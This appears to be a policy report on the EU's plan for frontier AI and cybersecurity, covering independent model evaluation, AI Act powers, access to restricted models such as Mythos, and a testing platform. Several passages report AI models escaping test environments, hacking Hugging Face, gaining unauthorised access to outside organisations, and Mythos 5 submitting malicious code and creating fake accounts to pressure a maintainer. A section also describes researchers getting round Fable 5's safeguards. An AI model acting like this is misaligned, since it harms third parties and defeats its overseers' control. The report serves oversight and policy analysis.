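The safety chapter of the Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff (Appendix 3.5) and to give any resulting reports to the regulator, the AI Office (Measure 7.4). The evaluation capacity could therefore operate without legal powers of its own.

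This only works for companies that sign the EU's code of practice. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, notes that signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, which is a strong incentive to sign. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can still avoid outside evaluation if they can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator. A European capacity to evaluate models would make the second exemption harder to use, which may be one of its most practical effects.

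The Commission stresses that the capacity will not be a conformity assessment body. Under the AI Act, such a body checks whether certain high-risk AI systems meet the law's requirements and issues the certificate their makers need before selling them. General-purpose models need no such certificate. The capacity's reports would neither authorise nor prohibit a model's release, and the AI Office would still have to judge whether the company had complied with the law. The capacity is also separate from the planned testing platform.

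The Commission expects one organisation, the evaluation capacity, to help companies comply, support the regulator and produce "early warning signals" of new risks. These roles could conflict, because a company will be less open with an adviser who might also warn others about its model. The Commission does not explain whom the evaluators would warn, or whether they could do so against the company's wishes.

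### Criteria for outside evaluators

The Commission also promised criteria for deciding who is qualified to do this work. The AI Office had started on them before the plan came out. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), dated 12 June, asked for experts to discuss how skilled and independent an evaluator should be. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 attended an online workshop on 15 July, eight days after the Commission adopted the plan.

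The AI Office has proposed scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence, a system it described on 21 October in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Evaluators would need expert knowledge of the risk in question, skill in testing models for it, and freedom from the AI company's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants broadly liked the proposal but had questions and concerns, and they suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may still change.

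Financial independence is difficult because, under the Code, the AI company chooses the evaluator. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for income has a reason not to upset them. Public money would reduce this problem for the European capacity, though the Commission has not said whether companies would pay for evaluations. Evaluators would still depend on the company for access to the model.

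On 27 November, the European Commission published a second *Call for participants*, in which the AI Office announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations. These give outside evaluators long-term access, much like an employee's, to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents. The AI Office asks, among other things, whether evaluators should see training data and incident records, what they may publish, and when a company may black out parts of a report. It also raises cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators, both common ways to stop auditors from getting too close to their clients.

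Embedded evaluation would suit cybersecurity well. A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and an evaluator who receives the finished model shortly before launch can do little about risks from that period. But embedding evaluators requires far more trust, and companies that are reluctant to share a model for a few weeks are unlikely to welcome evaluators for a year.

The criteria cover evaluators that AI companies hire, but not the independent experts the Commission may appoint to examine a model under the AI Act.

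### The call and who might answer it

No call for the evaluation capacity had come to light by early December 2026, though the Commission's date for it is 2027. On 17 November, the Commission opened two calls under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Its announcement, *Commission launches over €290 million to boost EU tech sovereignty and beyond*, describes 12 topics worth €297 million in total, with applications open until 18 March 2027. Four of the topics, worth €107 million together, concern AI, but the announcement does not mention an evaluation capacity. The nearest match is work on frontier AI with "safety by design", which involves building safer models rather than testing other companies' models.

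The Commission has named neither a budget for the capacity nor the programme that would pay for it. The choice of programme affects the timetable. The November calls give applicants four months, and Horizon Europe's rules allow up to eight more months between the deadline and the grant signing. On that schedule, a call that opened in January 2027 might not lead to a signed grant until the end of the year, leaving no time for the capacity to be "operational in 2027", as the Commission promised in its press release. A quicker procedure is possible, but the Commission would need to open the call early in the year.

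At least one group is an obvious candidate for the plan's evaluation work. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on 10 November that the AI Office had set up a consortium of two consulting firms, Capgemini and Wavestone, and the LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Capgemini will model new cyberattack risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and assess models when the AI Office asks. These tasks are very close to the work the plan describes, and the LNE is an example of the national expertise the Commission wants to build on.

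Woollacott does not connect the consortium with Key Action 1, however. The consortium works for the regulator, whereas AI companies would choose the capacity themselves. If the same firms did both, they could be helping the AI Office check one of their own clients. The Commission would need rules to prevent this, or would have to find other applicants. Other possible sources are the organisations at the July workshop and the AI Office's existing Network of Evaluators.

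Whoever wins the call will need safeguards for testing as well as skilled staff. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of the most experienced evaluators in the world, had a serious incident in July 2026. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that models it was testing for cyber capabilities took unauthorised actions against real people. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute reports no real-world harm and has since improved its isolation and monitoring of models. A new European evaluator would need similar protections before testing its first dangerous model, which is another reason to doubt that it could start within months of winning a call.

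### The Commission's powers and their use

The Commission can examine a model without waiting for the capacity, using the AI Act powers it gained on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), written for the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the articles of the Act that contain these powers. The table below adds what was publicly known about their use.

| Power | Article | Known use by early December 2026 |
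|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | Requests to more than 30 providers |
| Evaluate a model and request access to it | 92 | None found |
| Request that a company comply or reduce a risk | 93 | None found |
| Request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 93 | None found |
| Fine a company | 101 | None found |

A company that withholds information, denies access or ignores a requested measure risks a fine, so these powers are stronger than the word "request" suggests. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under the Act, the higher of the two applies.

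The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for makers of models that pose systemic risks, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) cites an Agence Europe report that the requests went to more than 30 providers. The requests covered security against threats, monitoring of models after release, and whether companies allow independent outside testing, which is the subject of Key Action 1. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

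Several incidents then put the AI Office under pressure to do more. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In another, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Citing that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office sent formal requests because it found these documents insufficient. Virkkunen confirmed on 14 October that the AI Office had sent requests but did not name the companies. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August round.

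The Commission has also threatened to go further. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) from the German site KIberblick. The site considers it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with specific incidents. But before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, it must evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern, and it had not announced any such evaluation.

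The AI Office also has few people to carry out evaluations. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported in July that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. Brando Benifei, an MEP who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks enough political backing, resources and technical expertise. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, argued in June that the AI Office must be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than rely on what developers tell it. The contract with the Capgemini group partly addresses this, but it brings in outside expertise and builds little inside the AI Office.

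Recent events support CEPS's concern about relying on developers. Soares reports that OpenAI did not submit a report required by the AI Act after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not yet enforce it. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

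A larger staff would not solve two other problems. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. A recall also has little effect on a model that anyone can download. The AI Act covers such a model if it poses systemic risks, but CEPS points out that copies spread across websites and countries, and no company can recall them.

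### Whether the duties apply before release

The incidents also revived the argument over how early the AI Act applies. The Commission told Soares that the duties of makers of advanced models apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage in building a model, so by the Commission's reading the duties begin months before release. Bertuzzi reported in July that technology companies dispute this. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that the AI Office has no authority over testing because the Act exempts research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation", centred on when a company puts something on the market, and says there is no clear consensus on models still in testing.

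The text partly supports each side. The lawyers base their argument on Article 2(8), which excludes "research, testing or development activity" on AI models before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, states that companies should evaluate models "in particular prior to" first placing them on the market. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

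The most sensible way to read these provisions together depends on whether the model eventually reaches the EU market. If it does, its maker must have evaluated it beforehand. The company can only fulfil that duty during testing, so it would make little sense for the research exemption to cancel it, and the Commission has the better argument. If the model never reaches the EU market, the companies' position is much stronger, because the law's main trigger is missing.

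The summer's incidents are harder cases because they happened during testing but affected real organisations. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that breaks out of a laboratory was not meant to be in such a trial, so the exemption might still apply. Until a court decides, the AI Office can test its interpretation only by using its powers and seeing whether the companies challenge it.

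Virkkunen's statement that the Act requires evaluation before a model enters the EU market is therefore broadly right, but the maker must do the evaluation, and the Act does not require the AI Office to approve the results before release. Its articles do not require an outside evaluator either. The Decoder made this point about an early draft of the Code, and Recital 114 mentions both internal and independent external testing. The requirement for outside evaluators comes from the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), whose safety chapter treats evaluations as "integral along the entire model lifecycle". A company that has not signed the Code could argue that thorough internal tests are enough. The subheading of Woollacott's article suggests that the Capgemini group's work could lead to mandatory technical audits before release, but the current Act does not provide for them.

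### Why the UK institute lost early access

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the company had declined to give AISI the model for testing before release, although it had given access to similar American organisations. AISI had never before missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Companies' past preference for AISI had seemed to suggest that they cooperate more readily with an evaluator that cannot punish them, and this case makes that explanation less convincing.

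The same thing happened three weeks later, on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which draws on reporting by *Politico*, says the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the UK institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for "every new frontier model". Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared.

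AISI's lack of regulatory power did not protect its access. For the September models, the reported reason was American government policy, not fear of a regulator. The reason for Mythos 5.1 is less clear, though the same policy could explain it. This weakens the argument that Europe would get more cooperation by separating evaluation from enforcement, but does not refute it, since AISI did test many earlier models.

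Releasing a model without AISI's test does not by itself breach the Code of Practice either. Appendix 3.5 requires a qualified independent evaluator but does not require it to be British or European, so one of the American organisations might qualify. A limited release can still fall under the AI Act, because supplying a model for commercial use in the EU can count as placing it on the market even if few customers receive it. If a European organisation was among the partners that received Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's duties under the Act probably applied.

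The planned European capacity would face the same American policy as AISI, with a shorter track record. Unlike Britain, the EU has a legal right to request access, backed by fines. That right is clearest once a model is on the EU market, which is too late for an evaluation before release. A company could also respond to strict demands by releasing its models later in Europe than elsewhere. The Commission's best chance may be to agree with Washington that European evaluators can start after the American review and before the model goes on sale in the EU.

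### Cooperation with other countries

The plan's chapter on international cooperation gives the Commission several forums for pursuing such an agreement, though it does not propose one. The most relevant is the Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the AI Office with the safety and security institutes of partner countries. AISI coordinates the network, whose members develop common methods for evaluating frontier models and exchange experience. Shared methods could spare a new European evaluator years of developing its own tests and reduce conflicting demands on companies. But they are of limited use without access to models, and AISI itself reportedly did not get early access to four American models in September.

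The Commission wants to cooperate through the G7, which includes the US and the UK, on standards for frontier models and on their evaluation. It plans to use the G7's existing working groups on digital technology and cybersecurity, starting with a shared understanding of the cyber risks. It also invites G7 members and other partners to help secure open-source software and to adapt how they handle vulnerabilities. The G7 is a better place than the evaluation network to raise the question of access, because the American policy reportedly comes from the White House, not a testing institute.

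The Commission promises closer exchanges with NATO on what frontier AI means for cyber defence, including through the alliance's planned Centre of Excellence on Artificial Intelligence. It also wants to discuss model evaluation in bilateral talks with partner countries and to encourage a structured dialogue between governments and the leading AI developers. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea of a dialogue in September, saying she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology, as Soares reports. None of these commitments has a date, and no agreement on access for European evaluators was publicly known by early December.

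## European access to restricted models

Independent evaluators need access to a new model for a few weeks before its release, while national cybersecurity agencies, hospitals and power companies need access afterwards, for as long as they have systems to defend. Key Action 2, the Blueprint for structured access, is meant for this second group and is due by 31 December 2026. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reported in September that the Commission and ENISA were working on the Blueprint, but no draft or public consultation was known by early December.

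### What the Blueprint should contain

The Commission accepts that AI companies may have good safety reasons to restrict a model, but objects that they often do not explain which organisations can get access or how to apply. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described the same problem from the applicants' side in June, when organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos.

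The European Commission wants the Blueprint to contain:

- criteria for access for each type of organisation: EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity companies and researchers
- a description of how to identify the eligible organisations of each type
- security conditions, so that giving them a model does not create undue risk
- a mechanism to speed up access, through which AI companies would also give early notice of planned access programmes and organisations that already have a model would share what they learn
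- contingency measures for when a company or a non-EU government restricts or withdraws access

The Commission firmly commits only to the criteria, writing that the guidance "will include" them but "should" cover the rest. Early notice may be the most valuable item on the list, because it would let European organisations finish their security checks before a programme opens. It would also require companies to reveal their release plans, which they usually guard closely.

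The Blueprint creates no duty for AI companies, so a company could keep its own rules. As a mild incentive, the Commission wants the Blueprint to identify safety measures that companies can use to manage systemic risk under the AI Act. The Code of Practice already gives the staged release of a model as an example of such a measure, but a company that wants to keep a model closed can cite the same example to justify doing so.

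### The providers' case for restriction

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argued that defenders needed a head start because the company expected other models to match Mythos Preview before long. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. Anthropic reported the flaw and the maintainers fixed it, but an attacker with the same model could have kept it secret.

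A company can instead release a model to everyone and block dangerous requests. Anthropic did this with Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check each request and block those that look harmful. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety. Anthropic also thinks no model can fully resist jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safeguards.

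Security staff and attackers both ask AI models to find flaws in code, so blocking such requests also blocks legitimate security work. AI companies therefore have to judge who is asking. OpenAI vets applicants, and Axios reported that those it approves get a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions.

This is a good argument for some kind of vetting, but it leaves open whom to admit. The twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Anthropic, were all based in the United States. Many of them make software that Europeans use, so Europe benefited from their fixes, but European organisations could not use the model on their own systems.

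Anthropic has since explained more of its reasons for refusing applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page from October, mentions applicants whose identity the company cannot confirm and countries where a government might force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some of the national authorities the Blueprint is meant to help could fall into this group. To influence Anthropic, the Commission and ENISA will have to address these concerns in the Blueprint's security conditions.

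### From the first talks to an offer

ENISA's attempt to get Mythos is the best available test of how Europe gains access without a Blueprint. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the Commission spent much of the spring negotiating for it. On 12 May, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reported that the EU still had no access, while OpenAI was widening European access to its own models.

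In May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen calling for ENISA to get the model, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the Commission and Anthropic met in San Francisco on 29 May. That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to the roughly 50 already in the programme.

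ENISA could not start immediately because the two sides still had to agree on how it would keep the model secure. Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cites a source who said the priority was to settle the terms for future access. On 9 June, while those terms were still unsettled, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners as an upgrade to Mythos Preview.

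### The US export controls

Three days later, on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

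A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic obeyed the order but argued that such a narrow finding did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company has an interest in saying so, and outsiders cannot fully compare the two positions because the government did not publish the order.

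The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations that the government had approved on 26 June, and said it was still coordinating with the government on other American and international partners. The formal end of the export controls therefore changed little for Europeans waiting for the model.

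### ENISA gets Mythos 5

On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine adds that ENISA may use the model only for defence. ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September, as Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) also reported.

Several earlier reports dated the start of ENISA's access to June or July. On 2 June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cited a *Financial Times* report that the agency had received access. CEPS listed ENISA among Mythos users on 17 June, and Bertuzzi wrote on 7 July that it had gained restricted access. But according to Digital Watch, an ENISA official said in early June that the agency had no active access.

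Most likely, Anthropic admitted ENISA to the programme around 1 June, and some journalists treated admission as access. ENISA may instead have used the older Mythos Preview during the summer, since the export controls did not cover it, and the September announcement may have concerned only Mythos 5. Regnier's words fit both versions, but Techzine's account of months of negotiation over the nature and scope of access makes the first more plausible. It is safest to say only that ENISA had working access to Mythos 5 by 10 September and that nobody has publicly confirmed any earlier use.

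OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had the model within about a week. European access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 took three months from its release in June. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) also uses this count. It is a fairer comparison than The Next Web's figure of five months, which starts with Mythos Preview in April.

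Even then, the difference reflects more than each company's willingness to help. The export controls took up 18 days of the three months, and the US government kept a say in foreign access to Mythos 5 afterwards. The two products may also differ in sensitivity. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed, but the reports do not make clear whether ENISA received Astra with its normal safeguards or a version adapted for security work.

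### The position after Mythos 5.2

On 6 October, Anthropic began letting security teams apply for one of three levels of access. Existing Glasswing members move to the highest level without new approval for current models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the version released in November is available to vetted organisations through the same programme.

If Anthropic counts ENISA as a Glasswing member, the agency should have been able to get Mythos 5.1 in October and probably 5.2 in November. As of early December, there was no known report or official statement that it had either version. Being two versions behind would matter, because Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on one of Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, compared with 61.7% for 5.1.

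### An electricity grid operator applies

Suppose a company that runs a European country's electricity grid wants to use Mythos 5.2 to examine its own software. Under the Blueprint, it would first have to show that it is an eligible type of organisation. This should be easy, because energy is a critical sector under the NIS2 Directive and member states keep lists of the organisations the directive covers. The company would then have to meet the security conditions, and the mechanism for speeding up access would help it reach the provider. The Commission has not said which body would run that mechanism.

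Anthropic would still make the decision under its own rules. A later version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the three levels:

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious code, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
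| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

All three levels include Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic considers the first level suitable for most operators of critical infrastructure. The grid company would have to verify its identity, describe its security work and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication. It would also have to replace its API keys, the codes that let its software connect to the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will require login methods that resist phishing and will stop accepting long-lived keys. A well-run operator could meet these conditions and apply without waiting for the Blueprint.

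The operator would need Red Team Access to run test attacks on its own systems, and this requires much more evidence. Anthropic asks for proof of a serious security programme, details of the testing team, and the operator's listing in a register for its sector. The Blueprint could help if the Commission and ENISA got AI companies to accept a common European register, because applicants from 27 countries would then not each have to explain their own national paperwork.

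Guidance would help least if the operator wanted to attack a copy of the grid's control systems to see whether the systems would fail. That probably requires Specialized Access, and Anthropic reviews every application for it "in collaboration with the US government". The operator would have to show what it could not do with Red Team Access. A European endorsement might strengthen the application, but US officials would help decide how a European company tests its own grid.

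### The June cut-off with a Blueprint in place

Suppose next that the Blueprint had existed in June and that the grid operator and ENISA were both using Mythos 5. The American order reached Anthropic at 11:21 p.m. on a Friday, Brussels time. The contingency clause would have applied, since it covers withdrawal by a company or by a foreign government, and this withdrawal involved both. Anthropic could not have given early notice, because it had no warning itself and the order took effect immediately.

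The Commission has yet to say what the EU would do in such a case. Under a sensible plan, ENISA would first warn every European user and find out what work the cut-off had interrupted, giving priority to vulnerabilities that the model had found but nobody had fixed. Users could then move to other models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still available and could find the flaws described in Amazon's report, though Mythos 5 was stronger on the hardest tasks. Meanwhile, the Commission and national governments would press the US government to lift the order.

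European organisations would be safer if they had already downloaded and tested at least one open model, even a less capable one. A second American provider would not be a sufficient backup, because the US later restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The table below shows what each party could do in the two examples.

| Party | If Anthropic refuses the grid operator | If Washington orders a cut-off |
|---|---|---|
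| Grid operator | Improve its evidence and reapply after seven days | Switch to another model |
| ENISA | Vouch for the operator's security | Warn users and pass on findings already made |
| Commission | Raise the case with Anthropic | Negotiate with Washington and coordinate replacements |
| Anthropic | Reconsider, or offer a lower level of access | Object to the order while obeying it |
| US government | Support or oppose an application for the highest level | Lift the order or approve particular users |

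Nobody in Europe could compel Anthropic to accept the operator, and neither Anthropic nor anyone in Europe could compel Washington to let the company continue its service. With the contingency clause, the cut-off would have been less disruptive but would probably still have lasted 18 days.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group where governments could settle such disputes before they lead to a cut-off. The group would put the question to the government that made the decision, which the Blueprint cannot do, but it would work only if Washington agreed to consult its allies before acting. Within a week of the order, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had called on the US government to lift it. However, Washington's reported policy in September of testing new models before the UK's institute could have them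 suggests that it is unlikely to agree to such consultation.

### Whether guidance or pressure works better

The Commission hopes that clear criteria will persuade AI companies to give Europeans access to restricted models, while The Record expects the EU to fall back on its market size and regulation. ENISA's experience offers some evidence for each view, but it is too early to tell whether the Blueprint will work.

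Anthropic had agreed in principle by early June, but the two sides then had to negotiate the terms of secure access. The argument for guidance is that they might have finished sooner if Europe had already had a recognised set of security conditions. It is impossible to say how much sooner, because the US government's controls delayed Mythos 5 at the same time.

The Commission has not said whether legal pressure helped ENISA get access to Mythos 5. The evidence that it did is mostly timing. The Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, and ENISA had Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the Commission's powers under the AI Act took effect on 2 August. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and in August it was also expanding access to Mythos more generally, alongside US government partners, as SecurityWeek reported.

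The AI Act is also a poor tool for getting access to restricted models, because it lets the Commission examine a model but not obtain one for a grid operator's daily security work. ENISA got the model it tested through a voluntary arrangement and for defensive use, although The Next Web treats the tests as an early example of the Act at work.

The European market gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with Brussels. Competition between them probably helps too, since OpenAI's quick cooperation made Anthropic's delay more embarrassing. But a threat to restrict Anthropic's sales in Europe over one closed model would be hard to believe, because European businesses would lose products they already use.

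Access has widened a great deal without any European guidance. About 50 organisations had Mythos in April, about 200 had been admitted by June, and since October any qualifying security team has been able to apply. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* said in August that the company would widen access in steps as its safeguards and support improved. The Blueprint will therefore come too late to secure access for ordinary defensive work. It could still be useful for the most sensitive uses, for new versions and when access is withdrawn, but in all three cases the US government may matter more than the AI company. The Blueprint seems likely to speed up agreements with companies that are already willing, but unlikely to change a refusal by the US government.

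### Buying access jointly

The Commission has also promised to explore with member states whether EU funding could pay for access when organisations need frontier AI quickly "for general use". One option is joint procurement, in which several public buyers sign a contract together. The Commission has given no budget or date for this.

Price is becoming less of an obstacle. Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40. At the new prices, a task of 50 million tokens, the limit in AISI's larger hacking tests, would cost between $400 and $2,000. A grid company could easily afford that, but a small hospital might not be able to afford to check hundreds of programs.

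For larger organisations, the main benefit of buying together would be better terms. A group of governments could ask to receive new versions at the same time as American customers, or to get several weeks' notice before a company withdrew a model for its own reasons. Anthropic could agree to both, but it could not promise notice of an American export order that takes effect on the day it arrives.

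## A secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence

Under Key Action 3, ENISA and the JRC have until 31 December 2026 to develop a secure platform where European organisations could test AI in cyber defence. An organisation with access to a powerful model still needs to test how well the model defends its systems. A hospital cannot safely do this on its live network, where a security tool that blocks the wrong connection could cut off a patient monitor.

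The idea is older than the current models. In June 2023, ENISA suggested that Europe needed test beds to study and improve AI-based security tools, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, ENISA recommends more testing and collaboration to limit cybersecurity risks*.

### Who runs it and who brings what

ENISA and the JRC will organise the platform with CERT-EU, Europol, other EU bodies, sectoral authorities and member states. The European Commission writes that ENISA, in coordination with the JRC, "should govern access" and combine the results. The Commission sets no admission criteria, but the intended users are public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure in sectors such as finance, energy, health and transport.

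Participants connect to AI models with their own access keys, bring their own tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their test methods. The platform supplies the simulated environment and shared rules on security and confidentiality. ENISA and the JRC therefore do not have to negotiate a licence with every AI company or pay for participants' use of the models, which keeps the project small enough to build in a few months.

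### Cyber ranges

The simulated environments are cyber ranges. *Cyber Range Features Checklist List of European Providers* (2025), from the European Cyber Security Organisation (ECSO), defines a range as a platform for building and using interactive simulations of an organisation's systems. These can include office computers, industrial equipment, mobile devices and the outside services they depend on. A range can also simulate attacks and users' everyday activity. The everyday activity is essential for testing defensive AI because the hard part is telling one malicious login from thousands of ordinary ones.

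Realism is difficult to achieve because software that simulates a network usually models normal conditions well but real failures poorly. Some ranges therefore reproduce the network more directly, as the JRC did with its EPIC test bed. EPIC recreated the computer network with a system called Emulab and used software simulators for the physical equipment (Siaterlis, Genge and Hohenadel, 2013). The researchers used it to explore how an attack on the power grid could go on to disrupt the railways.

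The Commission does not name the existing platform that the JRC could upgrade, and nothing published links it to EPIC.

Europe already has a good number of cyber ranges, many of them for training people. A European Commission article about ECHO, an EU-funded research project, gives the example of a nuclear power plant holding a highly realistic exercise on a copy of its systems. *Leveraging Cyber Ranges for Prototyping, Certification and Training* (2022) describes trials of ECHO's own range for certifying the security of new technologies and for research, as well as for training. In Germany, Research Institute CODE's *Cyber Range* offers training and tests of new security products, and users can import their own content.

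The Commission therefore wants to adapt and expand existing ranges, and to build new ones only in sectors that have none. That should save time and money, but a training range may not be suitable for testing AI. One convincing attack may be enough to train a team, whereas a fair test of an AI tool needs many attacks, a record of the right answers, and the ability to rerun the same scenario with a different tool.

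Companies can also pledge environments they already own, such as a bank's mock payment network. In return, they "may receive aggregated information" from relevant tests, subject to confidentiality rules. This is a modest reward for giving others access to a system that could show an attacker how the company's real network is laid out, but companies that want to influence which tools their sector adopts may still find it worthwhile.

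### Testing for use and evaluating for risk

The Commission separates the platform from the evaluation capacity planned under Key Action 1, and says the two kinds of work need different skills and resources.

| | Testing platform | Evaluation capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the AI do a particular defensive task well enough? | What serious harm could the model cause, and do its safeguards work? |
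| Who tests | Organisations that may use the AI | Independent evaluators |
| Example | Sorting alerts on a mock hospital network | Trying to make the model carry out an attack |
| Use of the results | Deciding whether to deploy the AI; informing ENISA's guidance | Reducing the model's risks; supporting compliance with the AI Act |

The two questions can have different answers, so a good result on the platform doesn't prove that a model is safe. A model that is poor at sorting alerts might be excellent at writing exploits, and a small, older model might sort alerts well and pose little danger.

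The distinction is much harder to make for tools that search for vulnerabilities, because defenders and attackers need the same skill. AISI uses cyber ranges to measure how dangerous models are. If an energy company discovered on the platform that a model could break into a widely used grid controller, the finding would be evidence of both the model's usefulness and its risk. The Commission has not said whether ENISA would pass such a finding to the AI Office.

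Keeping results from the regulator would probably make participants and AI companies more open, but it would be hard to justify ENISA withholding evidence of a serious danger. Requiring ENISA to report serious findings but not others would solve most of this problem.

### A hospital group tests an alert-sorting tool

The Commission has not published a test procedure or said what participants should measure, so the following trial is an illustration with invented numbers.

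Suppose a hospital group receives 10,000 security alerts a week. Nearly all are harmless, such as one triggered by a doctor logging in from a new phone. The group is considering an AI tool that reads every alert and marks the urgent ones for staff.

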